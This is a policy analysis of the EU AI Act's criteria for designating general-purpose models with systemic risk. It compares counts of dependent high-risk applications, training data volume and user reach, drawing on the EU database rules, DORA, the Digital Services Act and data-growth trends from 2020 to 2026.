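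Many products send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model, or keep a second supplier in case the first one fails. Counting such a product as dependent on every model it could use would inflate the totals. A rule could count only models that handle, say, at least 5 per cent of the product's high-risk requests in a quarter, and list the rest as backups.

**Version changes.** Suppose 150 high-risk systems run on a model, and 90 of them move to a new version when the developer releases it. With a threshold of 100, neither version qualifies, although together they still support 150 systems. Counting the whole model family would avoid this, but would also combine the developer's smallest model with its flagship. It would be better to combine the counts only for a version and the ones it directly replaces. Some products automatically use the "latest" version, so their providers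 may not notice a change unless the developer announces it.

A recruitment firm may buy a scoring service from a software company, which rents the model from a cloud company that hosts it for the developer. The recruitment firm may know only the software company. Under Article 25(4) of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component must agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added fines for breaking this duty. However, the agreement is with the supplier, and the duty does not expressly require each company in a longer chain to pass on the model's name.

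This rule is hard to apply to open-weight models. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Under a literal reading, a hiring firm would need an agreement with a developer whose model anyone can download without contacting them.

### One hiring tool, three models

Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool to 400 employers, who together receive a million applications a year. For each application, the tool sends four requests to model A, a cheap model that extracts education, jobs, skills and dates from the CV. It then sends one request to a stronger model, which scores the applicant. The stronger model is model B for 300 small employers, who receive 400,000 of the applications, and model C for the 100 larger employers, who receive the other 600,000.

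| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Customers | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Share of the 5 million requests | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of applicants scored | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Counting by product adds one to each model's total for this tool, while counting by customer brings all three models to a threshold of 100 through this tool alone. Splitting the one product among the models by their share of requests gives 0.8 to model A, 0.08 to model B and 0.12 to model C. This makes model A look ten times as important as model B, even though model A never scores anyone.

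Model A still belongs in the count. The European Commission treats AI systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A separate product that only extracted information from CVs would be exempt, but here the extracted information is used to calculate the score, and a wrong date could keep someone from getting an interview.

Counting products is the most practical method because providers already have to register each product and the number does not change when customers join or leave. A regulator would need the share of applicants scored to learn how many people a model helps to judge, and that figure has to come from the software company's logs.

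The product count also has a weakness, because it can depend on how employers obtain their tools. Suppose the 400 employers each set up a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants instead of buying a hiring tool. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that a user who chooses a high-risk purpose for such an assistant may take on the duties of a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the same warning to companies that create an agent to sift CVs. The model could then have 400 dependent systems instead of one, even though the same employers would be judging the same applicants.

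If the assistant's own provider markets it for every purpose, the assistant itself may be the high-risk system, and the count could fall back to one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a company becomes a provider in this way. A register could limit the distortion by listing tools that companies set up for their own use separately from products they sell.

### What the EU database records

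Article 49 of the Act requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them in an EU database before launch. The required details, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, include the provider's name and address, the system's trade name, intended purpose and status, and a brief description of the data it uses and how it works. Providers do not have to name the underlying model, so the Presidency's idea of asking for it at registration did not become law.

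The July 2026 amendment did not add such a field. Under the amendment, providers of exempt systems must still register, but they no longer have to summarise why they claim the exemption or name the countries where they offer the system. The amendment also created a code for generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models, but only to show which kinds of system an inspection body is competent to assess.

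Regulators can find some of the missing information in high-risk providers' technical documentation, which must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how they were used. Regulators can request this documentation, but reading thousands of files is less practical than searching one field.

Even with a model field, the database would give an incomplete count:

| Type of system | Where the provider registers it | Who can see the entry |
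|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit scoring | EU database | Everyone |
| Annex III systems that the provider considers exempt | EU database, with fewer details | Everyone, in most areas |
| Law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control | Restricted section of the EU database | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Critical infrastructure | National level | No EU-wide public list |
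| High-risk products under Annex I only | Not in this database | No one, through this database |

SpringLex and *Article 49, EU AI Act* reproduce the rules on restricted and national registration. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could count police and border systems that researchers cannot see. To include critical infrastructure systems, it would have to collect figures from member states. A medical device that runs on a foundation model would not appear at all unless it also had an Annex III use.

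The database also does not show how many customers each system has. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system, but private employers and banks generally don't have to. If all the customers in the worked example were private companies, the database would show one hiring tool and none of its customers.

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It did not postpone Article 49 itself. However, the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a complete register is unlikely before then.

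The delay happened partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers are meant to follow. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

Many older systems may stay out of the register for longer. The high-risk rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore remain unregistered for years. Replacing its underlying model might count as a significant change, but the amendment does not settle this. If it does, the providers who update their models most often will enter the register first.

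Adding a model field would cost providers little compared with their other duties. The appliedAI Institute cites an estimate that a company of 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. Keeping an official list of model names and versions would be harder. Without one, providers could enter the same model as "GPT-5", "OpenAI API" or "Azure".

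### Attempts to map dependence from outside

Researchers have tried to trace these dependencies without a legal register. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, presents a public map that links datasets, models and applications, such as Microsoft's Bing to GPT-4, on which it relies. By March 2023 the map had 356 links between 262 items, including 70 applications. It showed that one format can describe very different kinds of dependence, but its coverage was far too small for a legal count. The appliedAI Institute later found 2,451 uses of AI among startups in Germany alone.

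Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers much more data. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models on the site and drew family trees from the parent models that uploaders named. Uploaders can also say whether a new model is a fine-tuned copy, an adapter (a small add-on), a merger of several models or a compressed version. A standard field can therefore record dependence for a very large number of models, even when thousands of separate developers fill it in.

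These family trees show which models come from which, but not whether anyone uses the models to rank applicants. Their accuracy also depends on uploaders being careful. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often carried more permissive licences than their parents, in many cases violating the parents' terms. If developers do not reliably pass on licence terms, a regulator should not assume that they will pass on a model's name through several suppliers.

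Model developers have disclosed little about the applications that use their models. In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, from October 2023, only three of ten developers gave even a rough idea of how many applications used their model, and none reported which market sectors their model affected. The December 2025 edition again found companies especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects this has.

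### The EU's register of financial technology suppliers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of this kind for their contracts with technology suppliers. Firms record which service supports which part of their business and whether that part is critical or important. If it is, they also list the subcontractors that the service relies on and each one's place in the supply chain.

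National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three EU financial supervisory authorities, which designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. The authorities consider how many financial firms depend on a supplier, how important those firms are, how much damage a failure would do and how easily the firms could switch. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

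DORA shows that regulators can identify important suppliers from their customers' reports, without relying on the suppliers' own figures, but also that the first reports are likely to contain many errors. In a voluntary trial with 1,039 firms in 2024, only 6.5 per cent of the registers that the authorities analysed passed all 116 data quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so many of the errors were probably easy to correct. The full register has 15 linked tables. The first list of important suppliers appeared almost three years after DORA entered into force, and the suppliers on it pay fees to cover the cost of overseeing them.

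A register of AI dependencies could be much simpler, since it needs only a few extra fields for each high-risk system. But the companies filling it in would have less practice than banks, which have reported to supervisors for decades. A hiring startup, for example, may never have dealt with a regulator. AI models also have no official codes like the company codes that banks can use to identify most of their suppliers.

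DORA's registers cannot supply the missing data, even for banks. A bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud contracts with Amazon. Its register may list Anthropic further down the supply chain or not at all, and the bank does not have to say which version of Claude it uses.

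## Data size and user numbers in the EU AI Act

Six weeks after proposing the number of high-risk applications as a criterion, the Presidency circulated a draft that used the number of business users instead, so the negotiators never had to design a register of AI dependencies. The final Act includes training data volume, but only as one of several factors for the European Commission to weigh, and sets no threshold for it.

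### From the October note to the December deal

Parliament came closest to giving data size a threshold. For a meeting on 9 November 2023, its lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria for "high-impact" models: the size of the training data, the number of parameters, training compute and benchmark results. They did not include the number of high-risk applications. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, a news brief from an association of privacy professionals, describes the criteria as preliminary but as having firm thresholds.

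The talks then stalled over whether the Act should regulate foundation models at all. Agence Europe reported in late November that France, Germany and Italy opposed the Presidency's tiered approach. They wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of duties written into the Act.

On 28 November the Presidency sent the member states a draft, Council of the European Union note 16097/23, with two numerical thresholds. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would be presumed to have a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach. Either presumption was enough for the stricter duties to apply.

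Under a third route, the AI Office could classify a model by decision if its capabilities or impact were equivalent. An annex listed what the Office was to consider: the number of parameters or the quality or size of the data set, the cost of training, and benchmarks. Data size, which Parliament had proposed as one of the thresholds less than three weeks earlier, was now only part of one item in the annex.

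The draft dealt with high-risk uses separately, through duties on general-purpose AI systems. If customers could use such a system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to name that use in the instructions and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. One possible high-risk use would trigger these duties, so the number of such uses did not matter.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4's estimated compute was about a fifth of the November threshold but twice the new one. The compromise also dropped the separate trigger for reach. The change was apparently rushed, since the clause on individual decisions still refers to capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", although that clause is now point (b).

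Business users soon reappeared as a factor in the version that the Presidency circulated on 7 December, the day before the political agreement. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) analyses this version, which allowed the Commission to consider the number of tokens and parameters, the types of input and output, reach, and the number of registered end users. The threshold for reach was still 10,000 business users, but there was no threshold for end users.

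### A presumption for compute and a decision for everything else

The final Act kept this arrangement. Under Article 51, which Holistic AI's *Article 51* reproduces, the stricter duties apply to a model if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides, considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

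The two routes differ in who must act first. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must act first, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A provider whose model has been designated can request a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

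Deleting the reach trigger left the wording of the final Article 51 unclear. In the November draft, point (a) covered capability and point (b) covered impact, so a test of whether another model's capabilities or impact were equivalent made sense. The final text compares a model's impact with point (a) alone, which mentions only capabilities.

*Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, offers one way to read Annex XIII. It refers to an impact equivalent to that of the models the threshold captures, and treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, likewise reads Annex XIII as a separate basis for classification, based on size, impact and reach.

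Article 3(65) of the Act, however, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under this definition, wide use can make a risk from advanced capabilities more serious, but an ordinary model does not present a systemic risk merely because many people use it. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles. If the Commission designated a popular model of average ability, the provider would therefore have a serious argument against the decision.

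### Annex XIII, criterion by criterion

The version of the Act that the Council of the European Union published in May 2024 lists seven criteria:

| Point | What the Commission considers | Number attached |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Parameters | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set | None |
| (c) | Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | None in the annex |
| (d) | Types of input and output | None |
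| (e) | Benchmarks and other evaluations of capability | None |
| (f) | Market impact due to reach | Presumed high at 10,000 registered business users |
| (g) | Registered end users | None |

Point (a) does not distinguish between a model's total parameters and those it uses for each token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and uses 24 billion of them for each token.

Point (b) of the annex covers the quality or size of the data set and gives tokens as an example of a unit, so the Commission may use another. Including quality is an improvement on the Presidency's original metric. The Commission could give weight to a small but carefully chosen data set, and need not give much to 30 trillion tokens of duplicated web pages. But quality has no agreed unit, and the annex doesn't indicate how much quality would make up for a given shortfall in size.

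The amount of training data also helps determine which models the Act covers. The definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions training "with a large amount of data". The compromise of 6 December proposed a recital under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, could count as general, but the negotiators again set no number for the data.

Point (c), which covers compute, is mainly useful for models that fall below the Act's separate compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or whose compute is in doubt. If a company's account of its training run looks implausible, the Commission can consider what the run cost, how long it took and how much energy it used.

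Point (d) covers the types of input and output a model handles, such as text alone or text and images, and refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type. It mentions biological sequences but, unlike the revoked US executive order, sets no separate compute threshold for models trained on them. A model trained only on DNA might fall outside the annex, which applies only to general-purpose models.

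Point (e), on capability, is closest to what Google wanted in 2023. Under it, the Commission considers the model's benchmark scores, how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use.

Point (f), on reach, contains the only number in the annex. A model available to 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market, but not to present a systemic risk. The Commission must still consider the other criteria and decide whether the model presents such a risk. By contrast, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP comes under the stricter duties unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

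Point (g) lists the number of registered end users as a criterion but sets no threshold. The count excludes people who use a chatbot without an account.

Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, and the annex assigns no weights to its criteria. For example, Qwen3-0.6B's 36 trillion training tokens would count in favour of designation under point (b), while its small size and low compute would count against it under points (a) and (c). The Commission would almost certainly not designate such a small model, but this would be a judgment, because the annex has no rule that settles the matter.

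The Commission can check some of these criteria much more easily than others. Annex XI of the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the number of parameters, the training compute and the number of data points, which need not be tokens. A regulator can ask for this documentation. It does not have to include the number of business users or end users, so the Commission would have to request those figures separately or find them elsewhere.

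### Why users replaced high-risk applications

None of the published drafts explains the substitution. The note of 28 November lists the number of business users as one of its two thresholds without giving a reason. *Recital 111* gives reasons for using compute but only lists business and end users among the factors for designation. A question-and-answer page from the European Commission also names the number of users as a ground for designation, without explaining the choice.

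The October note had already suggested the number for the separate layer of systems "at scale". Kutterer observes that the December agreement borrowed from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant platforms. The Digital Markets Act uses 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users to identify "gatekeepers", companies that control access to a market. The negotiators seem to have applied the business-user half of this test to models.

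Convenience is a plausible motive. A model provider has a list of its registered customers but would need their help to learn which had built high-risk systems, and the EU register that might have collected this information did not exist. Industry opposition is a weaker explanation, because Google had also objected to user thresholds and had asked the negotiators to reject the whole layer for systems at scale.

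Counting business users selects different models than counting dependent high-risk applications. A model that 300 software companies use only for their hiring tools has far too few business users for the presumption in point (f). If 12,000 advertising agencies use a model to write slogans, it meets the threshold but supports no high-risk applications.

The wording of point (f) further weakens the business-user figure. The Digital Markets Act counts active business users, but the AI Act counts registered business users to whom a model "has been made available". If a cloud company with 50,000 business customers in the EU offers all of them a catalogue of 80 models, then on a literal reading all 80 exceed the figure, including any that nobody has ever chosen.

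### The Joint Research Centre's proposal for measuring reach

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) tried to turn these user numbers into a criterion a regulator could apply. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

They worry that a widely used model, even one without advanced capabilities, can gradually influence what a society believes. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation may sway only a few of the people who ask about the subject, but with millions of users it could affect public debate. A model might also spread gender stereotypes through the stories it writes, favour American cultural norms, or mislead people about climate change.

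Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They argue, however, that reach is almost certainly already causing harm in ordinary use, whereas the probability of the worst harms from advanced capabilities is disputed. This is a reasonable case for examining popular models, though the study does not measure how much any model has changed its users' opinions.

They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it input that it responds to. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an AI-written article or has an email caught by an AI spam filter does not. If the definition included indirect exposure, nearly every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model.

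This definition excludes the people the Presidency's metric was best suited to protect. If 400 employers each have two recruiters who use a hiring tool, the model behind it gains 800 users, no matter how many applicants the tool assesses.

The study also excludes the use of models in critical contexts such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, although Röttger and colleagues recognise that reach could be defined by where people use a model instead of how many do. This acknowledgement is the closest the Commission's experts came to reviving the count of high-risk applications.

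#### What each company would report

The proposal relies on monthly reports from every sizeable company that makes a model available, whether or not it developed the model. For each model, the company would report up to three numbers:

- registered users of its apps or websites who sent the model more than N requests that month;
- for services that need no registration, the unique internet addresses that did so;
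- users who made more than N requests through its API.

N should be above one, to exclude people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. Internet addresses are a noisier measure than accounts, since one person can use several addresses. For APIs, Röttger and colleagues prefer counting users to counting requests or API keys, because one user may make many requests and keys are not tied to a particular model.

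Counting only API users can greatly understate how many people use a model. A tutoring company may be a single API user while two million students use its app. Under the proposal, the company would report those two million users, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model.

Companies with few users would not have to report. Röttger and colleagues think a plausible reporting threshold would be in the thousands of users and would cover hundreds of companies. The number of users would affect a model's classification only once it reached the millions. Because no one knows how users in the EU are distributed across models, they do not suggest an exact figure and recommend collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds. They leave open whether the AI Act gives the Commission the power to require such reports.

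#### Downloads, surveys and double counting

Two easier sources of data, public signs of popularity and surveys, are both inadequate. Downloads from Hugging Face, mentions on social media and similar signs do not show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, or when a model has fallen out of use. Many of these signs do not exist for closed models, and developers could inflate some of them. Surveys would not rely on companies, but people rarely know which model they are using. A respondent may remember using ChatGPT, but the Act applies to a model such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A survey would also need a large sample every month to produce the monthly figures that Röttger and colleagues want.

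They accept that their method counts some people more than once. If five million people use a model through its developer's chatbot, two million use it through the tutoring app, and half a million use both, the reports add up to 7,000,001 users, with the tutoring company's API account counted as one. The true number is 6.5 million, so the total is about 8 per cent too high.

Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall, but offer no data. The effect could be large for a model that developers build into many products. If the same two million students use five apps that run on one model, the reported total is ten million users. The model would then exceed a threshold of three million users, even though only two million people use it. Removing the duplicates would require companies to compare their users' identities, which would greatly reduce privacy in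 exchange for a more accurate total.

#### Whether the duties would help

A reach criterion is useful only if the duties it triggers reduce the relevant harms. Röttger and colleagues compared their proposal with the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their obligations. The draft singled out four types of risk, all of which came from advanced capabilities. It listed discrimination and risks to democratic processes only for further consideration.

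Some duties would do little about bias. Protecting a model's parameters from theft, for example, matters when the model could help an attacker, but a stolen copy of a biased chatbot does hardly more harm than the original. Röttger and colleagues still find most duties general enough to apply, since a provider could include tests for bias in the risk report it must already write. They claim only that the duties are compatible with risks from reach. A provider designated for its popularity would have to do much work on dangers its model may not pose, and could satisfy much of the Code without looking closely at the harm that led to its designation.

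They also mention drawbacks that the study does not weigh. A reach criterion would bring more companies under the strict duties and could distract from the most dangerous models. The regulator would need experts on social effects as well as on security. Rules about political and social bias may also be more contentious than rules about weapons.

### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The EU has applied a firm user threshold for several years under the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, face the act's strictest duties once the Commission designates them. Companies must publish their user numbers at least every six months. A service loses its designation if it stays below the threshold for a full year, as happened to the adult site Stripchat in 2025.

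A company and the Commission can disagree widely about who counts as a user under the Digital Services Act. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and those of other sellers on the same website, but it is a platform under that Act only for the other sellers' offers. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando attributed about 31 million of them to the platform, based on the other sellers' share of sales, and challenged its designation in court.

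The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. It held that the Commission could presume that all 83 million of the company's visitors had seen other sellers' offers, because Zalando could not show which of them had. Zalando said it would appeal. The threshold was not in doubt, but one counting rule put the company far above it and another put it well below.

AI providers could have the same dispute. Suppose an assistant has 60 million users and sends their hardest questions to a more powerful model, which handles questions from only 10 million of them. If the provider does not record which users reached the powerful model, it may be unable to show that a regulator is wrong to count all 60 million as that model's users. The ruling interprets a different law, so it is not binding on this point, but it gives companies a good reason to keep records.

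A week after the Zalando judgment, the same court ruled on challenges by Meta and TikTok to the fees that large platforms pay for their supervision. The fees depend partly on user numbers, which the Commission had calculated with its own method. The court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set out that method in a delegated act, a more formal type of legislation. It allowed the fees to stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the procedure. Decisions that rely on a counting method for AI models could also be annulled if the Commission introduced the method informally.

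Amazon made a more basic objection, that online marketplaces do not pose systemic risks however many customers they have. The General Court rejected this in November 2025, finding that lawmakers could reasonably expect very large marketplaces to pose such risks. Legislation can therefore lawfully use user numbers as a proxy for risk if it does so clearly, which the AI Act does not, given its definition of systemic risk.

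The Digital Services Act cannot supply the missing figures for AI models because it requires user counts only for services. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. That number covers every model behind the feature and excludes people who used the same models through other companies' products.

### No public designation by late 2026

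As far as public records show, by early December 2026 the Commission had neither designated any model under Annex XIII nor published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires.

Models may still carry the stricter duties, because any model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to qualify without a decision by the Commission. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass that figure in the coming months. Without the list, outsiders cannot see which providers have notified the Commission or whether any have won an exemption.

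The Commission has not treated designation as urgent. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document that listed further rules on the designation criteria among the tasks the Commission had "de-prioritized" for the year. The priorities included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which adds that it was unclear whether the postponed items might still follow in 2026. The Commission can designate a model without these rules because Annex XIII already applies, but it would have to explain for the first time how it weighs the seven criteria.

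The other way to start a designation is a warning from the scientific panel, which has had little time to issue one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that the panel of 60 experts had only recently held its first meeting. The announcement covers complaint forms, a channel for whistleblowers and a new scientific adviser, but mentions no designated models.

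The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Its recipients, which the Commission did not name, included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The replies may give the Office a better idea of how much data these companies use. As Mondaq describes them, neither set covered how many businesses or people use a model.

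## Whether the two criteria are future-proof

The AI Act's compute threshold dates from December 2023, and by July 2025 France, Germany and several experts wanted it changed. The Presidency had anticipated this problem when it suggested data volume and dependent high-risk applications as more "future proof" metrics. "Future proof" can mean three things.

A criterion has a lasting number if today's threshold will still pick out the right models in several years. It has a lasting link if the metric keeps tracking capability or impact as developers change how they build models. It is easy to update if regulators can correct it soon after it goes wrong. An income tax threshold, for example, has a lasting link and is easy to update, but it has no lasting number. Income remains a reasonable measure of what people can afford to pay, and parliament can raise the threshold every year, but inflation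 makes any fixed figure too low over time.

### How efficiency gains affect compute and data thresholds

The Presidency seems to have reasoned that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. A data threshold does not have this problem if the amount of data needed for a given capability stays the same.

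The point about compute is well supported. Hooker notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, an earlier model with more than 20 times as many parameters. This example also gives some support to the Presidency's view of data. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, Llama therefore used more than four times as much text but only about a fifth of the compute. A data threshold set between the two models would have covered only Llama, the better model, while a compute threshold between them would have covered only Falcon.

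Other efficiency gains also reduce the need for data. In the experiment on the Aurora supercomputer, a mixture-of-experts model matched an ordinary one after training on an eighth as much text. A data threshold can therefore still work if developers train smaller models on more data, but not if better designs or better selection of text reduce the amount of data they need.

Thresholds also become outdated in two opposite ways. As budgets grow, more models cross the threshold, and it would have to be raised to cover only the leading ones. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models that fall below it. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes both options for the EU's compute threshold. Raising it would cover fewer models and fit the EU's current efforts to simplify its digital rules, while lowering it would take account of the Chinese developer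 DeepSeek's success in training models cheaply.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models it is meant to cover. The Presidency wanted to cover models that go beyond the state of the art, so its threshold would have to rise with the leading models. A legislator worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help build a weapon, would have to lower the threshold as models needed less training to gain that ability. The same choice applies to a data threshold.

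### What research the Presidency may have meant

No published work clearly matches the "some research" behind the Presidency's remark about data. Read literally, the remark means that developers will keep using the same amount of data, so a data threshold could stay at the same number. If the Presidency meant instead that the relationship between data and capability would stay the same, the threshold would remain linked to capability.

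*Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, forecast that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026, and that dataset growth might then slow. It predicted rapid growth in data use until that limit, rather than flat use throughout.

Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper is a candidate for the second reading, because its rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has proved stable. However, under this rule, the recommended amount of data increases with model size. Neither work supports the claim that the amount of data would stay the same.

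### Data use from 2020 to 2026

The record since 2020 contradicts the literal claim, at least for the two years after the Presidency made it. The table lists one well-known model with a high disclosed token count for each year.

| Year | Model | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion |
| 2021 | Gopher | 0.3 trillion |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion |
| 2023 | Falcon 180B | 3.5 trillion |
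| 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 trillion |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion |

The number of training tokens rose 120-fold from 2020 to 2025, growing by a factor of about 2.6 each year. In October 2023, a legislator who accepted the Presidency's view might have set the threshold at 5 trillion tokens, well above the amount used to train Falcon 180B. Meta passed that figure six months later with Llama 3 8B, one of its smallest models at the time.

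Since 2025 the disclosed counts have levelled off. Inkling's total of 45 trillion is higher, but it includes images, audio and video. The Presidency may therefore prove right, but about a later period than it had in mind. However, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose only that they use more than 10 trillion text tokens, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies with the strongest models have also stopped increasing the amount of text they use.

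### The limits of human text

Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024. They estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate adjusts for the text's quality and for how many times developers can usefully repeat it in training. If existing trends continued, they expected developers to be training on datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032.

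Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. At the growth rate of 2020 to 2025, a developer would reach 300 trillion in 2027, about two years after Qwen3. If the recent plateau lasts, it will take much longer.

Token counts could keep rising after developers run out of human text, because developers can generate more text with models. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model with 20 billion active parameters could write 10 trillion tokens with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a fifth of what the K2-Horizon flagship used in its main training phase. The size of a training set would then depend partly on how much compute the developer has, which is the measure the Presidency wanted to supplement.

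Reinforcement learning adds capability with little new text. If more progress comes from it, a threshold for the amount of training text will no longer indicate capability, even if the number never looks out of date.

### Why neither flat nor growing data use helps

If data use stays flat, a data threshold can stay the same for years, but it can no longer separate new models from old ones. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models of 2026, on slightly less text than Alibaba used for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B a year earlier. No token threshold can include V4-Pro without also including Qwen3-0.6B. If data use grows, the threshold can separate generations of models for a while, but then becomes outdated, as a compute threshold does.

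A data threshold should arguably last longer than a compute threshold, because data use grows more slowly than compute. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, compute rises with the square of the data, so a fourfold increase in compute goes with a doubling of data. Compute grew about fourfold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, judging by the estimate for GPT-4.

But slower growth in training data does not make a data threshold last longer than a compute threshold. Suppose a regulator wants to cover models trained with 100 times the compute of today's leader. If compute grows fourfold each year, developers reach that point after about 3.3 years. The matching data threshold is only ten times today's data, so if data doubles each year, they reach it in the same time. Data grew faster than this from 2020 to 2025 because developers trained many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.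 A data threshold based on the 20-token rule would therefore have become outdated sooner than the compute threshold.

A low data threshold is more likely to last if regulators use it only to exclude models trained on very little text, because they would not have to keep updating it to match the leading models. But it is less reliable than it was in 2023, since a developer can now distil a strong model into a smaller one without repeating the original training.

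Technical change also makes the counting rule outdated. A rule written in 2023 would probably have covered web pages and books, but might have left out practice attempts or text written by other models. A regulator would have to keep revising both what counts as a token of training data and the token threshold.

### High-risk applications and the growth of adoption

The number of dependent high-risk applications has a more lasting link to its target than training data volume does. A hiring tool counts as one high-risk application whether its model learned from web pages, synthetic textbooks or practice attempts. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, criticises training-compute thresholds as a departure from the Act's originally technology-neutral approach. The same criticism applies to data thresholds, which rest on the assumption that models learn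 mainly from large collections of text.

A fixed threshold for the number of dependent high-risk applications is less likely to last, because the count changes with adoption. Suppose 2,000 high-risk systems in the EU run on foundation models and one model supports 40 of them, or 2 per cent. If the total triples and the model's share stays the same, it will support 120 systems and cross a threshold of 100. This is the right result if the aim is to catch every model whose faults can affect many people, but a threshold meant to single out the few most important models has to rise as the market grows.

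A threshold based on a model's share of high-risk applications would adjust automatically as the number of applications grew. If each application ran on one model, at most 20 models could each support 5 per cent or more of the total. But in a fast-growing market, a model could be below 5 per cent even though it helped to assess millions of people.

No one can sensibly choose either number yet, because the EU register will have few entries before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. That date is at least fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so further delays to the technical standards will not automatically postpone it again.

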